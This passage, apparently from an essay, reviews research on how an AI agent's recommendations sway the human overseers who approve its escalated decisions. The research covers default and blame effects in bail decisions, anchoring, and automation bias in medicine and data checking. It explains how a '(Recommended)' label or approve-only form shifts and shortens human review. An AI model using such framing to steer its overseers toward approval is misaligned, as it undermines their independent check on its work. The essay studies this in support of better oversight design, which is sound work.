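Nearly all of this evidence concerns true defaults, which take effect when people do nothing, such as automatic enrollment in a retirement plan or organ donor registry. Some coding agents have worked this way, adopting the recommended option when a timer ran out. But when the agent waits for the developer to answer, "A (Recommended)" has no effect until she selects it. She has to press a key for either migration, so A saves her no keystrokes, although it may save her some thinking. Neither option is in place yet, so she has less reason to feel that choosing B means giving something up.

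A label says outright which option its designer thinks best, while a default only hints at it. If Jachimowicz and colleagues are right that endorsement is one of the stronger causes of the default effect, removing the default but keeping the label could leave much of the effect in place. Their studies can't confirm this because they excluded any comparison without both an opt-in and an opt-out version. Better evidence comes from courts, where a judge has to make a decision whether or not an algorithm recommends one.

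### The cost of overruling

An overseer may also follow a recommendation because she fears being blamed for overruling it. Suppose the developer rejects A and runs B, and B goes wrong. Her colleagues can see in the log that the agent recommended A, and they will ask why she ignored it. If she approves A instead and the deliveries fail, she can say that the agent recommended it.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a model of this. Their main example is a judge who must release or jail a defendant before trial. The judge can make two mistakes. Jailing someone who would have behaved costs c_I, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses the court date costs c_II. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal cost, Δ, which the judge feels only if a decision is wrong and also went against the algorithm:

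| Decision | Defendant would behave | Defendant would offend or not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Jail | c_I, plus Δ_I if the algorithm recommended release | 0 |
| Release | 0 | c_II, plus Δ_II if the algorithm recommended jail |

Let P be the judge's probability, after hearing everything, that the defendant would offend or not appear. Without the personal costs, releasing has an expected loss of P × c_II and jailing has one of (1−P) × c_I. The judge should release whenever P is at or below

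p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II).

If the algorithm recommends jail, releasing now has an expected loss of P × (c_II + Δ_II), and the threshold falls to

c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

If the algorithm recommends release, the threshold rises to

(c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I).

When all these costs equal 1, the judge would release at any risk up to 50% without the personal costs. With them, the limit is 33% after a recommendation to jail and 67% after a recommendation to release. The judge therefore jails or releases a defendant with a 40% risk depending on the recommendation. This effect is separate from any information in the recommendation, which P already includes.

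McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the damage with a simple example. The judge and the algorithm each get a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant would offend exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half. If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1 and overruling adds no extra loss, the judge does best to overrule a jail recommendation when their own number is 0.25 or less, which is a quarter of those cases. If wrongly overruling adds a further loss of 1 (Δ_II = 1), the cutoff drops to 0.17. The judge then overrules a third less often, but someone watching only the error rate might not notice, because errors in these cases rise only from 12.5% to 13.9%.

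The effect on the developer can be larger, because her judgement in the earlier examples is a plain verdict for A or B and is right 80% of the time. With no penalty for overruling the agent, she follows her own verdict as long as the agent is right less than 80% of the time. Now suppose each wrong migration carries a penalty of 1, plus another 1 if she overruled the agent. She then overrules it only if the probability that A is right is below one third. A verdict for B divides the odds for A by 4, so once the agent is right more than 67% of the time, she approves A regardless of her verdict, and her approvals carry no information. If the agent is right 70% of the time, she makes the right decision 70% of the time, compared with 80% if she had seen no recommendation.

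McLaughlin and Spiess prove in general that a higher Δ never makes people follow recommendations less often and never improves their decisions. They also show that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. These results assume that the person and the designer otherwise care about the same things. If they disagree about how bad each mistake is, pressure to follow the recommendation may bring the decisions closer to what the designer wants.

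Part of Δ can come from institutional pressure. A doctor who departs from accepted practice is more exposed to a malpractice suit if the patient suffers. The pressure is often one-sided, because nobody observes that a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But Δ can come from loss aversion alone. If the judge measures outcomes against what the recommended action would have produced, and gives losses λ times the weight of gains, then Δ equals (λ − 1) times the ordinary loss from the mistake. Setting λ = 2 gives the numbers in the examples above.

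The effort of overruling works slightly differently. It is a fixed penalty, d, that the judge bears for departing from the recommendation even if the departure turns out to be right. After a recommendation to jail, the threshold becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II). A person with a high d may keep a recommendation she knows is wrong if correcting it is more trouble to her than the mistake. This is a risk with forms that offer only "Approve" and leave the user to write out any alternative.

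### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

This theory is hard to test because an algorithm's recommendation usually arrives together with its prediction. If judges follow a new recommendation, they may be responding to what they learned about the risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case where the prediction came before the recommendation.

Judges in Kentucky decide by telephone, usually within a day of an arrest, whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. A court officer gives them the facts of the case. From March 2011, a fixed scoring system sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk, and officers could tell the judge a defendant's level. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no recommendation for high-risk ones. The scoring stayed the same, so if recommendations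 mattered only as information about risk, the judges' decisions should not have changed.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases decided without money bail rose 15 percentage points relative to the trend in high-risk cases, from a base of 31%.

But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 15 points could therefore come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, whose scores were almost the same. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because of the risk label itself and because more people just above the line had earlier felony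 convictions. The difference of 6.2 points is the first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

Albright then used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the moderate–high line avoided money bail, this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

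A second check used people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. The judges could tell from the facts they heard that these defendants were low risk, so the label added no information. The share without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a lenient mistake from the judge to the legislature. The data fit this explanation but also fit others. The recommendation came from elected lawmakers, and some judges may have accepted it as a legitimate view of how many people should be in jail. A judge who overrode it also had to give a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright shows convincingly that something other than risk information changed the decisions, but we can't tell from the study how much of the effect came from fear of blame.

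*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* gives more direct evidence of the role of blame. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. An election makes mistakes riskier for the judge without making the algorithm more accurate. Defendants offended and missed court about as often as before, so the extra compliance did little for public safety.

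These are the closest cases here to a "(Recommended)" label on a question that waits for an answer. They also show that a label is far from fully controlling the decision, since even after a rise of 15 points from 31%, Kentucky judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of the low- and moderate-risk cases. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that such reforms in Kentucky and Virginia barely changed how many people were in jail, and that some judges followed the recommendations far more closely than others. Albright measured only the first bail decision, so both findings can be true.

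### When to recommend and when to make people choose

Accepting the recommendation still saves the developer time and loses her little if the agent is usually right and she wants what most developers want. Her overrides may even make things worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges overrode no better than at random. Discouraging overrides would prevent mistakes by these judges and suppress hardly any information, but it would also deter the other 10%, whose overrides are worth having.

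The main alternative is an active choice, in which nothing happens until people pick an option. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick, 2009) studied a company that once required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own. Three months after joining the company, employees who had to choose had reached a savings pattern that otherwise took 30 months. So people had been putting off the decision rather than declining to save.

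Carroll and colleagues also worked out that active choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and their needs differ widely. A default is better when people have similar needs or understand the subject too poorly to choose well.

The more developers' needs differ, the fewer of them a single default suits, and active choice can become the better option. Suppose a wrong migration counts as a loss of 10, the time to make a choice counts as a loss of 1, and a developer who has to choose gets what she needs 95% of the time. Active choice then has an expected loss of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If everyone keeps the default without thinking, the expected loss is 1 when the default suits 90% of them and 4 when it suits 60%. The default is therefore better only if it suits more than 85% of developers.

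For organ donation, active choice and presumed consent produce similar numbers of donors. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* recounts a suggestion by Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudging, that making people choose might register as many donors as presuming their consent. Johnson and Goldstein's figures fit this, at 79% under active choice and 82% under presumed consent. But under active choice, each of the 79% has said yes, and a doctor who later consults the register can rely on that.

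A new employee chooses a retirement plan once, while a developer may face dozens of escalated questions in a day, which strengthens the case for recommendations. Still, the conditions from retirement plans apply fairly well to escalations. When the agent has read the code and the developer hasn't, a recommendation on a technical question helps her, as it would help an employee who doesn't understand investments. Developers want different things for their shops, so on those questions the agent should let her choose with no option marked. This is the reverse of OpenAI's early planning instructions for Codex.

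## How a recommendation pulls the overseer's own estimate

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value or answer on a person's own judgement. It changes what a developer thinks, so even her honest answer can partly repeat the agent's estimate. By contrast, a developer who keeps a default or fears blame may approve while privately disagreeing with the agent.

The pull is easiest to see when the answer is a number. Suppose the agent asks the developer how long Migration A would keep the shop offline and adds that it expects 10 minutes. She would have said 30 without seeing that figure, but now she gives 24 as her sincere estimate.

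In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, but people who saw 10 answered 25% on average, and those who saw 65 answered 45%.

### Two explanations of anchoring

The older explanation is insufficient adjustment. The developer starts from 10 minutes and, if that seems implausible, adds a few minutes at a time until she reaches a figure that seems plausible. If anything from 20 to 45 minutes seems plausible to her, she stops at 20 when she starts from 10, and at 45 when she starts from 90.

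The other explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To judge whether ten minutes could be right, she first looks for reasons it might be. She remembers that the customer table is small and that the last migration went smoothly. When she makes her own estimate, these facts come to mind more easily than the slow server does.

Epley and Gilovich's *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) applied the two explanations to different situations. It held that people adjust from starting values they come up with themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain values that someone else supplies. An agent's estimate is of the second kind, so selective recall seemed to explain its effect better. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues' *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025) reports that researchers have since dropped this distinction and that key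 results supporting selective recall failed to replicate.

Röseler and colleagues then tested insufficient adjustment, the idea that people adjust away from a suggested answer but stop too early. If this explains the pull, hurrying people should strengthen it. In one experiment, 368 people saw an example answer and then estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood. A time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. The example answers strongly shifted estimates both with and without the limit, by about the same amount. Across four preregistered experiments with 898 people, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02. In the two experiments that replaced typed numbers with a visual scale or a choice between two answers, anchoring largely disappeared.

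A third explanation is that people dislike making extreme adjustments. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants, in which people were less likely to adjust by a given amount when it was close to the maximum allowed. If that holds for escalations, the range of answers a form allows also affects how far the overseer adjusts. For example, the developer's 30 minutes would look extreme on a slider that ends at 35.

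None of these explanations is secure, although the pull on typed numbers is easy to reproduce.

### Weight on advice

Weight on advice is the fraction of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The developer moved from 30 to 24 after the agent recommended 10, so the weight she gave its advice is (24 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. For advice from other people, the average weight is commonly 0.2 to 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022).

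In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, a person can reject the advice, adopt it, or compromise. If half the overseers ignore the agent and half copy it, the average weight on the advice is 0.5, the same as if everyone weighted the advice and their own estimate equally. The agent learns nothing from a copied answer, but a compromise still contains the overseer's own view, and an agent that knew her weight could recover it. If w is 0.3, the recommendation is 10 and she answers 24, then her first estimate must have been 30, because 24 = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30.

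In practice the agent doesn't know how much weight she gave its recommendation, which varies between people and between questions. If it treats her 24 as an independent second opinion and averages it with its own 10, it gets 17 minutes, whereas the average of the two independent estimates is 20. The agent's estimate then gets 65% of the weight instead of 50%.

People also anchor each other's estimates. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) studies people who mention their own estimate when asking for someone else's. *New article in OBHDP* (2024), a summary by the journal that published the study, gives the example "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" Mentioning an estimate helps the asker make a good impression, but averaging the two opinions then helps less because they share errors. A follow-up, *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick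 and Soll, 2025), argues that people are more likely to share their conclusion the more deeply they have thought about a decision. A coding agent that has just read every file about addresses is in much the same position.

Advice from AI often gets more weight than the usual 0.2 to 0.3, though the figure depends on how researchers calculate it. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated a weight of 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for a human expert, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. That method counts cases more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast. Averaging over participants instead gave 0.44 for the human expert and 0.41 for a personal AI assistant. When people saw advice from both AIs, they gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35.

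### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how much an AI's prediction pulls specialists' own estimates. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round.

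The 560 estimates made with AI fit a weighted average of the expert's own earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44). The AI's weight was 0.48 under time pressure and 0.41 without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

These weights probably overstate the pull, because no group made the second round of estimates without AI. An expert who looks at an image again will usually give a slightly different answer, and any answer close to the truth will also be close to an accurate AI's. Suppose the true percentages vary across images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and every estimate, human or AI, has an independent error of 17 points. The same calculation would then give the AI a weight of about 0.41 even if the experts had ignored it. Real experts tend to repeat their errors on the same image, which reduces this distortion by an amount that can't be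 determined from the data. The countdown also made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate. A less accurate first estimate predicts the second one less well, which could explain part of the measured rise in the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

The AI very likely had some influence, since the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. One common DNA sequencing method needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked which side of that threshold each estimate fell on. In 67 cases, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38. An overseer's estimates can therefore become more accurate on average while more of her yes/no verdicts are wrong.

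The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some experts may have been able to tell good predictions from bad ones, but the missing comparison group matters most for this result. Even without the AI's influence, experts who moved closer to the truth on a second look would also have moved closer to the AI's prediction when it was right.

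### Changing the displayed score

Showing different people different advice about the same case avoids this problem. Researchers did so with COMPAS, software that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

In a first experiment, 225 crowdworkers each judged 40 real defendants from short profiles. Those who saw no score predicted correctly 54.2% of the time, and those who saw the COMPAS score 51.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time. A written warning about possible racial bias in the scores made no significant difference either. Going by accuracy, the score seemed to have little effect.

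The second experiment used the same 40 defendants but altered the scores. One group saw scores lowered by three points and the other saw scores raised by three points, within a range of 0 to 10. Participants' own risk ratings then averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The displayed scores differed by at most six points between the groups, so at least a third of that difference carried over into people's own ratings. The first experiment measured only whether decisions were correct, which can miss how much the machine's score influences a person's answer.

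### Does more time help?

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving people more time to reduce the pull of an AI's recommendation. In the study, 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a class, using facts about each student and an AI's prediction. On eight of the 36 questions, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per question and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

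In a second, less encouraging experiment, 479 participants could see three useful facts that the AI lacked. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten seconds when it was high. On low-confidence questions that the AI got wrong, people working alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time, compared with only 37.5% for people who had the same time and the AI's answer. Another group also learned whether the AI's confidence was high or low, and was right 43.8% of the time. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, with or without AI.

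Later work on time pressure gave mixed results. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following rules on the screen. In the first experiment, they switched a timer on and off, and people who had worked with the timer kept working in much the same way without it. In the second, each of the 316 participants worked either with the timer throughout or without it throughout. Time pressure then made people follow more of the AI's wrong answers when they saw those answers before deciding. Swaroop and colleagues also cite earlier research in which time pressure raised reliance on AI in some set-ups and lowered it in others.

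Time may have made no difference for the 898 people because Röseler and colleagues asked mostly for facts, such as the length of a river, that people either roughly know or don't. More time gave them nothing new to examine. The student profiles and the alien rules, by contrast, contained evidence that people could use if they had time to read it. Time may therefore help an overseer check a recommendation without weakening the anchor itself. If so, a longer pause on the downtime question would do little unless the developer can look up the size of the table.

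### Is it a bias to follow good advice?

Economically minded critics of this research object that moving towards good advice is sensible. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this case in detail against Rastogi and colleagues. Rastogi's team told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and chose practice questions on which it reached that accuracy. In the main part of the first experiment, only 58% of the predictions that participants saw were correct. Participants who trusted what they had been told had good reason to follow the AI, and Collins is reluctant to call behaviour biased when it rests on information designed to deceive.

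Rastogi and colleagues' own model supports this criticism. They define anchoring as raising the likelihood ratio of the AI's answer to a power greater than one. With a power of two, an overseer who should weigh a recommendation at 4 to 1 weighs it at 16 to 1, as if counting the same source twice. Weighing it at 4 to 1 is not anchoring under this definition. But the experiments measured how often people agreed with the AI, and agreement also rises with justified trust.

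Collins also points out that conditions which made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, and argues that the usual problem is that people give good advice too little weight. Considerable evidence supports this, including research described in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022), in which people's estimates would have been more accurate if they had given advice more weight. The ChatBench workers also gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

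To call a pull excessive, we need to know how large it should have been. If the developer's and the agent's errors are independent, the best weight on the agent's estimate is

w* = (precision of the agent's estimate) / (sum of both precisions),

where precision is again one divided by the variance of the error. If they are equally accurate, w* is 0.5. If the agent's typical error is twice as large as hers, its variance is four times as large and w* is 0.2. Her actual weight of 0.3 is too low in the first case and too high in the second. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for choices: people should accept advice more readily when the AI is much better than they are, and reject it more readily when it is worse.

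Three kinds of experiment help separate anchoring from sensible advice-taking:

- **Altered scores** prove that the display changed the answer, because the cases are otherwise identical. They don't prove bias by themselves, since the COMPAS participants had some reason to trust the score. If researchers also state truthfully how accurate the altered advice is, they can compare people's weight with w*.
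- **Uninformative anchors** have a correct weight of zero, so any pull is anchoring. In one study, German researchers had judges roll rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Judges who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight.
- **Advice known to be wrong** also has a correct weight of zero if it is completely worthless. The agent could tell the developer that its ten minutes came from a different shop's database, and researchers could compare her answer with that of someone who never saw the figure.

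Röseler and colleagues used the third design. They told 180 people that each river was longer or shorter than a given figure, which was about half or double the true length. Estimates were 1,567 kilometres higher on average after high figures than after low ones, although the rivers were equally long on average. Not all of that gap is bias, because being told that a river is "shorter than 6,000 kilometres" gives people information about its length.

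Collins is right that much of what researchers call anchoring could be reasonable advice-taking, and the pathology and Rastogi experiments can't rule this out. The wheel and dice experiments show that some pull remains even when the number carries no information. The distinction between anchoring and advice-taking matters less for the agent than for the developer. If she sensibly gives the agent's estimate a weight of 0.5, half of her answer comes from that estimate, and the agent can't count that half as a second opinion.

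### When people push away from advice

Seeing advice first can also push people's estimates away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who formed their own first and then revised it. Those who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it.

In one experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a bonus for coming within three years. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was typical of what people would say unaided. Half the participants saw this number before the photograph. They trusted it less than the others did, and tended to give an answer a little above or below it. According to Rader and colleagues, people who see advice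 first are also more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further clues.

The second experiment, with 1,232 people, included bad advice, such as telling participants that a 40-year-old was 20 or 60. This time the advice pulled guesses towards the wrong age among people who saw it before guessing. People who guessed before seeing any advice were more accurate overall, but both groups did better than people who received no advice.

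Adjustment from a starting value could explain both results. Suppose the developer would find anything from 20 to 45 minutes plausible and would normally say 30. If the agent suggests 90, she moves down and stops at 45, well above her unaided answer. If it suggests 30, she starts in the middle of her range, so any adjustment moves her away from 30, perhaps to 27 or 34. Across many developers these small moves cancel out and the average stays near 30, so researchers who look only at averages would miss the effect.

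We should therefore expect the agent's estimate to pull the overseer's answer toward it when the overseer would otherwise have said something far from it, and to push the answer slightly away when the overseer would have said something close. Being pushed away doesn't make the overseer's answer more independent. A developer who changes the agent's estimate from 30 minutes to 34 may have no evidence for the extra four minutes, and the agent would be wrong to treat the difference as a correction.

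If the overseer writes down her own estimate before seeing the agent's, that estimate can become an anchor too. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues had participants from South Korean universities rate companies' credit, then let them revise their ratings after seeing an AI's. Participants were more likely to revise when the two ratings were far apart, but they were still anchored to their first rating. Writing down her estimate first still gives the agent a estimate from her that its own hasn't influenced.

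The developer can only accept or reject the recommendation, which leaves no room for a small push, so a pull seems more likely. It would work by changing how she reads the options. DeKay (2015) describes experiments in which people receive information one piece at a time and interpret each new piece in favour of whichever option is already ahead. If "(Recommended)" puts A ahead before she reads further, A's ten minutes offline may look minor and B's extra code may look like a serious drawback. In those experiments, people's own developing preferences decided which option was ahead, so it is a guess that an agent's label would have the same effect.

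## How a recommendation reduces checking

Anchoring affects how the developer interprets the evidence she reads, but a recommendation can also affect how much of it she reads, because it changes the question she has to answer. If the agent asks an open question, she has to work out what the evidence supports, which means finding out how large the customer table is and who uses the address field. If the agent recommends Migration A, she only has to look for a reason to object, and she approves if she doesn't find one.

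People tend to stop looking sooner when they are asked to approve an option than when they are asked to choose one. Suppose a reviewer would read eight files to choose a migration from scratch, but reads only three to approve migration A. If A is wrong, the sign of it is equally likely to be in any one of ten files, and she never sees a problem that isn't there. Her approval after three files has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, compared with 1/0.2, or 5, after eight. An agent that was 80% confident in A should now be 85% confident, compared with 95% if she had read eight files. She still formed a judgement rather than approving automatically, but she based it on less evidence.

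Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, encountered this change of task while preparing a fact-checking experiment. Participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict on it and the documents behind the verdict. When asked whether the claim was true or false, three test participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted people to pay attention to the AI, so they changed the choice to using its prediction or doing more research, and added a five-minute limit. Two further participants then focused more on the AI. This is weak evidence, because the test had only five participants and the researchers changed two things at once, but a form that offers "Approve" may have the same effect without anyone intending it.

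### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The developer makes this mistake if she approves A when she could have remembered the delivery company. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. She makes this mistake if the migration would also collide with the nightly backup and she doesn't think of the backup because the agent never mentioned it. Errors of omission are a particular danger with escalations because the agent chooses what to ask about, and an overseer who expects it to raise every risky decision has less reason to check the decisions it doesn't raise.

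In the classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

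Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They guessed the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so overconfidence in it doesn't seem to explain these errors. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

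Even so, the aid improved overall performance, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. People gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, one that failed on more than about 20% of events would leave them worse off than having no aid.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Telling them that they must verify each instruction, displaying the word "Verify" beside it, or adding a second crew member made no significant difference. None of the remedies reduced omissions. Reminding people to check, or having a second person approve, may therefore do little to reduce errors when an AI escalates a decision.

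### Checking figures from company reports

An experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, is closer to the way people now review an AI's work. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, with the question of whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors. They randomly varied three conditions:

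- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Workers who flagged a figure as wrong either had to type in the correct one or didn't.
- Workers either could or couldn't earn a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

The scores cover the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions printed on the screen. We would expect this if people mostly compared the suggestion with the table and stopped when they found a match. But errors about definitions are also harder to catch, and Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

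Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). Ten tables are too few to show whether attention would have faded over a working day.

Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also flagged more correct figures as wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that people who like AI may be poor at checking it. That may be true, but the sceptics also had an advantage because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time, their false alarms could easily have outweighed the extra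 errors they caught.

Requiring workers to type a correction made them flag fewer figures and miss more errors. Beck and colleagues present this as a harmful shortcut, and it is the result most relevant to forms that make overriding harder than approving. Yet accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% compared with 66%), and the two groups didn't differ once the analysis controlled for workers' characteristics. The requirement must therefore have deterred at least as many mistaken flags as correct ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless flag.

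### Evidence from medicine

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
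|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so the 37-point gap in their row can't be attributed to wrong suggestions alone. If these readers would have scored 70% on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and correct ones raised it by 12.

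*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to practice, since the AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases. The error rate matters because it determines whether checking is worth the effort. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, and a missed error is 10 times as bad as the effort of one check. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 12.5% of suggestions are wrong. So a radiologist might reasonably check everything in such an experiment but stop checking an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. However, no patient's health depended on the experiment, so the participants may have been less careful than at work. The rate of missed errors in practice could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

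A 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, included readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, and the AI wrongly marked harmless features on some scans. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating for suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced ones stayed at 19. Experience gave full protection here but only partial protection in the mammography experiment, though 30 readings per group is too few to confirm this difference.

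Doctors may defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In breast screening, two readers often assess each image. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. Some of what we call automation bias may be a general reluctance to overrule whoever answered first.

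Routine use can also lead people to distrust an AI. In a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect bleeding in the brain, 51% said they trusted it when it agreed with them, and 3% when it didn't. Fewer than one in five considered its false alarm rate acceptable. People don't always act as they say they do, but these answers suggest that the radiologists don't routinely defer to the tool.

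A recommendation that agrees with a person's first impression can also reduce checking, by making them surer of it. In a 2026 study, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, it was often because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only how confident they were, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Their extra confidence came from the AI, so it isn't further evidence that the AI was right.

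A recommendation that conflicts with the overseer's first view can also prompt her to look again. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, clinicians did better with an AI's summary and recommendation than with no AI, but a summary alone made no significant difference. The paper suggests this is because people under time pressure look for evidence that supports their first idea, and a conflicting recommendation makes them consider another.

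### Does an explanation help people check?

An explanation can help the developer check a recommendation or merely persuade her to accept it. If the agent writes, "A is safe because no other software reads the address field," she can compare this with what she knows about the delivery company and reject it. An explanation such as "A is simpler and follows good practice" gives her another reason to agree but little to check. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations mostly persuaded people, increasing their blind trust in the AI.

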